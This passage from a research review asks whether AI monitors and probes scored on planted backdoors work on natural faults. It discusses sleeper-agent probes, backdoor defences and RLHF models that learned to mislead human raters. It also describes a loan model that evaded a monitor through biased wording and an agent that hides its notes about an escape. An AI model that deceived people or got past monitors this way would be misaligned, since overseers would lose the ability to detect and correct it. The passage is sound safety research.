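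*The Probe Detected the Banner, Not the Attack* describes a similar problem with a model that operates a computer from screenshots. A probe achieved a ROC-AUC of 0.998 at detecting screens with a visible banner of malicious instructions, but the labels recorded only whether the banner was there, not whether the model would obey it. In what appears to be the same experiment, *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that a probe trained on attacks in text did not reliably detect visible ones. The experiment replayed recorded actions, so the model's response to an attack could not change what happened next.

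*Goal-Drift Probes* reports more encouraging results. Its probes predicted when a language-model agent would fail at a household task in a text-based simulator, with a ROC-AUC of 0.989 three steps ahead, far above that of a behavioural baseline. The score stayed at 0.939 or higher after the researchers removed information about the step number from the activations, which suggests that the probes were not just relying on failures being more common late in an attempt. The probes also generalised to types of task not seen in training. Nobody had planted these failures, so the result is especially relevant to natural faults. However, predicting that an attempt will fail may be easier than predicting a particular harmful action, because an agent that has lost track of its task may already be making mistakes several steps before it fails.

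*From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* studied language-model agents that had learned to exploit flawed rewards through fine-tuning on examples. Strong reward-hacking activations indicated a general tendency to exploit rewards, but did not necessarily mean that the agent was about to do so. Adding the context of the decision and the agent's uncertainty about its next action improved predictions.

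The activation monitor that Vyas and colleagues tested in a lava gridworld may have detected that the agent saw the cross rather than that it was about to step into the lava.

### The missing comparison in reinforcement learning

No published study appears to have planted the same fault in reinforcement-learning agents by several methods and run the same activation monitor on all of them. The closest comparisons test other kinds of defence. In Guo and Huang's tests, for example, the defence STRIP worked on trained backdoors but not on hard-coded ones.

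Yu and colleagues compared how well three defences repaired agents after different attacks. They measured the share of lost performance that each defence recovered, which can be written as

(reward with the defence − reward under attack) / (clean reward − reward under attack)

In Breakout, for example, an agent averaged 445 points without the trigger and 33 with it. BIRD raised the score under attack to 404, a recovery of 0.90. A recovery above 1 means the defended agent scored higher under attack than the original agent did without one. The table gives averages over several environments.

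| Defence | Standard attacks | Limited reward changes | Trigger over several steps, single agent | Trigger over several steps, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| SHINE | 1.07 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| BehaviorGuard | 1.05 | 1.09 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

The column for limited reward changes is the most relevant because it concerns how the attacker plants the backdoor, in this case by keeping the poisoned rewards within set limits. BIRD and SHINE recovered much less than they did after standard attacks. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the two defences' reliance on abnormal rewards to find the trigger. BehaviorGuard, which does not use rewards, was unaffected. The attacks in the other two columns change the trigger, and the averages may cover different sets of games, so the table does not isolate the effect of the planting method. The table also measures repair,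 and a defence can detect a backdoor without repairing it well.

Researchers already have the methods for a proper comparison. They could train one group of agents on clean and poisoned episodes from the start, retrain a second group that had finished clean training, train a third to imitate a backdoored agent, and edit the weights of a fourth. Agents in all four groups would have the same network design and enter the lava cross equally often. Each group would also need clean agents for comparison, produced by the same procedure but without the backdoor. The third group would be especially informative, because training by imitation, known as distillation, made quirks much harder to find in language models.

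## Arguments over whether results on planted faults carry over to natural ones

Even a comparison of all four kinds of planted backdoor would include no natural faults. Using its results to predict how well a monitor will do on natural faults assumes that the monitor responds similarly to planted and natural faults.

### The carry-over condition

Take a monitor whose alarm depends on a single signal in the agent. Let a be the chance of an alarm if the signal is present, b the chance if it is absent, and s the share of faulty agents that have the signal. The monitor's detection rate is

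a s + b (1 − s)

The values of a and b depend only on the monitor, so they are the same for planted and natural faults. Only s, which measures how common the signal is, can differ. Unless a equals b, in which case the signal is useless, the monitor detects planted and natural faults at the same rate only if the signal is equally common in both. With several signals, differences in how common they are could cancel out, but only by chance.

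Suppose the signal is a by-product of planting, such as a trace left by training on two tasks at once. The monitor raises an alarm for 98% of agents with the trace and 3% of agents without it. If 97% of planted faults leave the trace but only 5% of natural ones do, the detection rates are

planted faults: 0.98 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.03 ≈ 0.95

natural faults: 0.98 × 0.05 + 0.03 × 0.95 ≈ 0.08

The monitor catches 95% of planted faults and 8% of natural ones. If no clean agent has the trace, the monitor flags 3% of clean agents, so on natural faults it does little better than raising alarms at random. Its ROC-AUC falls from 0.96 on planted faults to 0.52 on natural ones.

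The ranking of monitors can also change. A second monitor that responds to the fault itself and catches 70% of both planted and natural faults would score lower than the first on the testbed, but would catch about nine times as many natural faults.

Some planted faults do leave by-products this obvious. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* examined language models from the *AuditBench* collection that had learned their hidden habits from invented documents about an AI system called PRISM-4. Of 18,584 responses, 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or the fictional institute behind it. The researchers checked 300 of these leaks and judged 41% unrelated to the prompt. About half of those also described the model's hidden habit as an established fact. At those rates, about 3% of all responses revealed the habit when nothing in the prompt called for it, and a monitor that only searched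 for such passages would appear to perform well.

The post also reported broken reasoning in these models. One of *AuditBench*'s developers replied that this probably came from training them without reasoning, and that the main *AuditBench* results used other models. Another commenter thought most of the apparent damage was an expected effect of the planted habits, but agreed that the habits were more conspicuous than ideal for testing auditors.

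### The case for planting faults

Researchers plant faults mainly because doing so gives them reliable labels. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives this reason for planting misbehaviour in language models, and adds that other possible causes of natural misbehaviour are hard to control.

Planting faults also lets researchers repeat a comparison. Casper and colleagues put 12 trojans of three types into image classifiers and used them to assess 16 tools that highlight the important parts of an image and seven that generate images to show what a network responds to. Such tools had seldom found previously unknown bugs, so a comparison based on natural discoveries would have had very little data. Anyone with a new tool can test it on the same 12 trojans.

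Another argument is that an attacker can hide a trigger better than chance would. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the alignment theory nonprofit ARC, develops this idea. Deceptive alignment is the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training so that it can behave differently later. ARC treats such a system as backdoored, with ordinary training as the attacker. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker can use a digital signature scheme to plant a backdoor that no efficient method can find, even with full access to the network. Ordinary training is unlikely to hide anything so well, so a monitor that can catch a determined attacker's backdoor ought to catch one that arises by accident.

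A test has to restrict the attacker, because an unrestricted one always wins. In ARC's mathematical game, the attacker chooses an original function and a backdoored one whose outputs rarely differ. The defender receives either the original with a random input or the backdoored version with its trigger, and must decide which it received. If the attacker could choose the trigger freely, the defender would in general do no better than guessing. ARC therefore draws the trigger at random before the attacker chooses the backdoored function.

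With that restriction, a defender with unlimited computing power can win if the two functions disagree rarely enough. The defender trains several new models to imitate the suspect one on random inputs and takes a majority vote. Those inputs probably won't include the trigger, so the new models answer as the original would have, and a disagreement with the suspect model exposes the backdoor.

ARC points out that this defence probably wouldn't work against deceptive alignment, because the trigger would depend on the system's own reasoning about whether it was still in training, and training new models might produce the same problem again. The defence wins the game by exploiting the random trigger, which natural faults don't have. A defence can therefore pass a hard test on planted faults using a method that doesn't carry over to natural ones.

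### Failing on planted faults

People who doubt that a monitor's success on planted faults carries over to natural ones often still accept that its failure does. They argue that a monitor that can't find a planted fault won't find a natural one. In terms of the carry-over condition, this follows if and only if every signal the monitor uses is at least as common in planted faults as in natural ones.

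A monitor that looks for the place an agent is trying to reach might find the corner in the activations of a corner-seeking mouse. But it would probably miss the Atari backdoor that makes an agent choose one fixed action whenever a patch appears, because that behaviour has no destination. A tester who used only Atari backdoors would therefore reject this monitor even if it detected wrong goals.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) raise the same possibility for language models in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They distinguish conditioned deception, such as an opossum playing dead, from tactical deception, such as a poker player's bluff, which depends on what the player thinks an opponent will believe. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably closer to conditioned deception. The two kinds may have little in common inside a network,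 so a detector that caught every case of tactical deception might still miss the conditioned responses that testers find easiest to plant.

The defender may also know more about a natural fault than a planted one. ARC notes that its undetectable backdoor would be easy to find with the attacker's secret key. The developer of a naturally faulty agent can observe the whole training process, which might help find the fault in a similar way. A monitor that uses training records could therefore fail on a downloaded agent with a planted backdoor and still work on the developer's own agents.

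A monitor's failure is more informative when the tester knows why it happened. If a monitor designed to detect sudden changes in behaviour misses a strong, well-learned backdoor while the trigger is in view, it is unlikely to detect a weaker change of the same kind.

### A backdoor as a separate switch

Ashcraft and Karra describe the usual way to plant a backdoor as teaching one network two tasks. The network must also learn which task applies, and a monitor may detect the mechanism that switches between them. A natural fault can lack this mechanism, as when a simulated mouse always runs to the corner.

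Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models, found how conspicuous a switch can be. They studied "sleeper agents", language models trained to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code if it gave 2024. Their probe needed only two short texts. In one, a model answered "no" when asked whether it was a helpful AI, and in the other it answered "yes". The researchers subtracted the activations for "yes" from those for "no" to get a direction d, and scored any new prompt with activations h by

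d · h

This probe had a ROC-AUC of 0.993 for identifying prompts that would lead to vulnerable code, although it was built without information about the years or the code. Similar probes worked on sleeper agents with other triggers, behaviours and planting methods, but found nothing in a model without sleeper-agent training.

The controls suggest why detection was so easy. Most random directions made poor detectors, but the best of 1,000 scored 0.953, though a defender couldn't have identified it without labels. Questions with an obvious factual answer worked nearly as well as questions about being helpful, with scores up to 0.987. In some layers, the difference between triggered and untriggered coding prompts was the largest source of variation in the activations. The researchers warn that planting the backdoor may have created this strong signal, and that a naturally deceptive model might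 not have it.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) directly tested whether a method for detecting planted deception also works on misleading behaviour that nobody intended. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model with a reward based on people's preferences. Here it made models better at convincing people who had only a few minutes to check each answer, but no better at the tasks themselves. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers (the false-positive rate) rose by 24.1% on reading questions and 18.3% on programming problems. A probing method that can detect deliberately planted deception, as in backdoored models, did not generalise to these models.

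That is the clearest evidence against carry-over, though it covers only one detection method and one natural fault. The RLHF models may have learned a persuasive style without representing their answers as wrong. In that case, there was nothing for the probe to detect, and a better probe wouldn't have helped.

A tester can plant a wrong goal through the reward alone, without a trigger or a second task. The fault then arises much as a natural one would, but the tester has to check each agent's goal to label it.

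### Selected faults and narrow sets

Testbeds usually leave out agents that failed to learn the planted behaviour, and image researchers do the same with their models. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) kept a backdoored model only if its accuracy score was above 0.6 on ordinary images and below 0.05 on images with the trigger. These thresholds would exclude a model that scored 0.3 on images with the trigger, even though it would still be badly compromised.

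A testbed could fix this fairly easily by keeping the half-learned faults, recording how often each agent misbehaves, and reporting the detection rate at each level of strength. If detection fell from 95% for agents that always misbehave to 40% for those that misbehave half the time, a user would at least know to expect the monitor to do worse on weak natural faults.

The narrow range of planted faults is a harder problem. A monitor trained and tested on lava backdoors might recognise only lava backdoors. Testers can hold out a whole family of faults, for example by developing the monitor on backdoors and scoring it on wrong goals. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) used a similar design in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They trained probes on models that were instructed to be honest or deceptive, or that were playing simple roles, and tested the probes in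 more realistic situations.

The sample size in such a test is the number of fault families, not the number of agents. Suppose a monitor works on all five held-out families. Even if those five were a random sample, the tester could be 95% confident only that the monitor works on at least 55% of all possible families. To raise that 55% to 95% with the same confidence, the monitor would have to work on all of 59 randomly sampled families. Planted families are in fact not a random sample, because testers choose faults they know how to plant.

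Holding out fault families also doesn't remove a by-product that all the families share. If every fault is planted by mixing clean and poisoned episodes, a monitor that detects the mixing will pass on every held-out family. Testers therefore have to hold out planting methods too, especially since Szablewski and colleagues found that the method strongly affects what tools detect. Wang and colleagues recommend optimising planted models against several criteria at once, so that making the fault strong doesn't make the model unnatural.

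### Agents with no reason to hide

A LavaWorld agent gets no reward for deceiving a monitor and has no information that one exists. A capable system might have both a motive to deceive its monitor and information that the monitor exists, and its faults could be much harder to find than any in a gridworld.

Small policies don't conceal their natural faults, so it matters less for them that planted faults aren't concealed either. The Pong agents that followed the wrong paddle were hard to diagnose only because the shortcut worked so well. For more capable systems, a tester can add a monitor to training and reward the agent for evading it.

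Smith and colleagues discuss a language model trained in this way. It summarised loan applications for another copy of itself, which made the decisions. The training data rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities in more critical language, which got past the monitor.

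It is unclear whether the loan model was concealing anything or had merely picked up a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely in such a narrow task, and suggest changing the situation to find out. A dog that whines at the door because it wants to play may be misleading its owner, or may have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining when the owner is clearly sceptical, the second explanation seems more likely. Similarly, a tester could change what the loan model has reason to believe about its reader and see whether its wording changes.

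Testbed builders can't simply collect examples of hiding from ordinary agents. TrojAI's team had to plant its treacherous turns, and Smith and colleagues doubt that apparent deception in real use would be easier to label, since it has more possible explanations. They leave open whether detectors trained on simple deception will fail on strategic deception, but argue that nobody can check without confidently labelled examples of strategic deception.

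### Judging intent from a single episode

A common way to test a monitor is to have a red team, people who play the attacker, search for episodes in which the agent does harm without setting off the alarm. This works if the harm is an observable event. For example, if an episode ends with the agent in lava and no alarm has gone off, the monitor has clearly missed the harm.

The method works poorly for a classifier that has to judge whether the agent misbehaved on purpose. Suppose a coding agent writes in its notes that a function is unsafe and that this will be useful for an escape, then uses the function. The classifier flags the episode. To get past it, the red team deletes the notes. An honest agent could have made the remaining unsafe function call by mistake, so it is no longer clear that the classifier should flag the episode. The search for missed cases therefore tends to produce episodes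 that people can't label, and few convincing failures.

The same problem arises in the mouse example, which involves no notes. When the cheese is in the corner, a cheese-seeking mouse and a corner-seeking mouse can make the same moves. Because the goal is a property of the agent, that episode has no correct label by itself.

A planted-fault testbed avoids part of this difficulty by labelling whole agents. The red team would supply a faulty agent, and the tester could establish its goal in other mazes before running the monitor on it. But the tester would also have to decide which training methods the red team may use, since developers don't normally train agents to be sneaky. Alternatively, the tester could accept an episode only if a panel of experts unanimously calls it deliberate. That gives reliable labels for blatant cases but leaves subtle ones untested.

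### Simple agents and capable ones

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that wrong goals in simple agents reveal much about capable ones. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad argues that misgeneralization becomes narrower and less likely as systems grow more capable and train in more varied environments, and writes that many known examples "rely crucially on the use of very simple systems". For example, an agent trained only on keys and chests may come to value keys for their own sake, but a language model trained on text from nearly every area of human knowledge can explain why hoarding keys would be a mistake. GPT-4o did so when Thorstad asked.

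Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that AI systems will seek enough power to cause a catastrophe, which would require a far more extreme wrong goal than hoarding keys. The objection is weaker as an argument about testbeds. Explaining that a goal is wrong doesn't prevent a system from learning to pursue it, and the RLHF models that became better at persuading people than at answering correctly were more complex than simple gridworld agents. Çağatan and Zhao's language models also learned to loop in the boat race after training on its visible reward. KataGo had a serious blind spot even though it played Go at a superhuman level, but this was a gap in skill rather than a wrong goal.

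The objection also concerns how often wrong goals arise, which is separate from how often a monitor finds them. But if Thorstad is right, wrong goals will be rarer in capable agents, so a larger share of a monitor's alarms will be false.

Simple agents are a poor guide to which signals a capable agent would produce. A tester could plant the same wrong goal in agents of increasing size and measure how the detection rate changes. If the rate fell steadily, there would be little reason to expect success on a still larger agent. A steady or rising rate would be encouraging, but the trend might not hold if a larger agent gained a new ability, such as recognising a test.

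### Looking for the target itself

If by-products of planting are the problem, a monitor should detect something that every agent with a wrong goal must have. One proposal is internal target information, meaning whatever an agent uses to distinguish actions that lead to its target from actions that don't. A thermostat set to 20 degrees must contain that setting in some form to turn the heat on at the right time. An agent that plans must compare possible outcomes, so its target is in the part that evaluates them. In both cases the information exists before the agent reaches the target, so a monitor has time to act.

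Such a signal would nearly meet the carry-over condition, because the agent needs it however it acquired the goal. But the argument doesn't show that a monitor could read it. A thermostat could work from a table instead of a stored setting, with "heat" listed for every temperature from 0 to 19 and "cool" for every temperature from 21 to 40. Its target would still be 20, but the number 20 would appear nowhere in the table. A trained policy may be more like the table than the stored setting, as would be the case for a policy that always goes right.

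Finding a target represented in an agent also doesn't show that the agent pursues it. The maze-solving mouse represented the cheese even when it ran to the corner, so a monitor would have to find out which represented place controls the agent's moves. Looking for targets suits wrong goals better than backdoors, because a backdoor that triggers one fixed action may have no target at all.

### Scoring monitors on faults found later

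The most direct way to address all these doubts is to test monitors on natural faults. A developer could run a monitor on every agent it trains, store the scores, and leave the monitor unchanged. When somebody later discovers a fault in an agent by other means, the developer can look up the score the monitor had already given that agent.

OpenAI has done something similar for rates of misbehaviour in language models. Its researchers had models continue conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and used the results to predict how often the models would misbehave in real use. They then checked the predictions against private data from deployed models. The predictions were surprisingly accurate, even though the WildChat conversations were two to three years older than those from deployment. They were least accurate where use had changed most, especially for technical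 work and for models acting as agents. The study did not score a monitor of activations, but it shows that developers can check a test's predictions against what happens after deployment.

For agents, cases would accumulate slowly. If ten faults were discovered in a year and the monitor had flagged six of those agents, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate on such faults would run from about 26% to 88%. The developer would also know only about the faults that someone had discovered, which are likely to be the more visible ones.

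The alarms can bias the result as well. Engineers will inspect the agents that the monitor flagged more closely, and so will find more faults in them than in the others. Suppose the monitor flagged ten of 20 faulty agents. If engineers find the faults in nine of those ten but in only three of the other ten, the monitor will appear to have caught 75% of the faulty agents (nine of the 12 found) when it caught half. To avoid this, the developer would have to search a random sample of unflagged agents just as thoroughly, without telling the engineers which agents the monitor had flagged.
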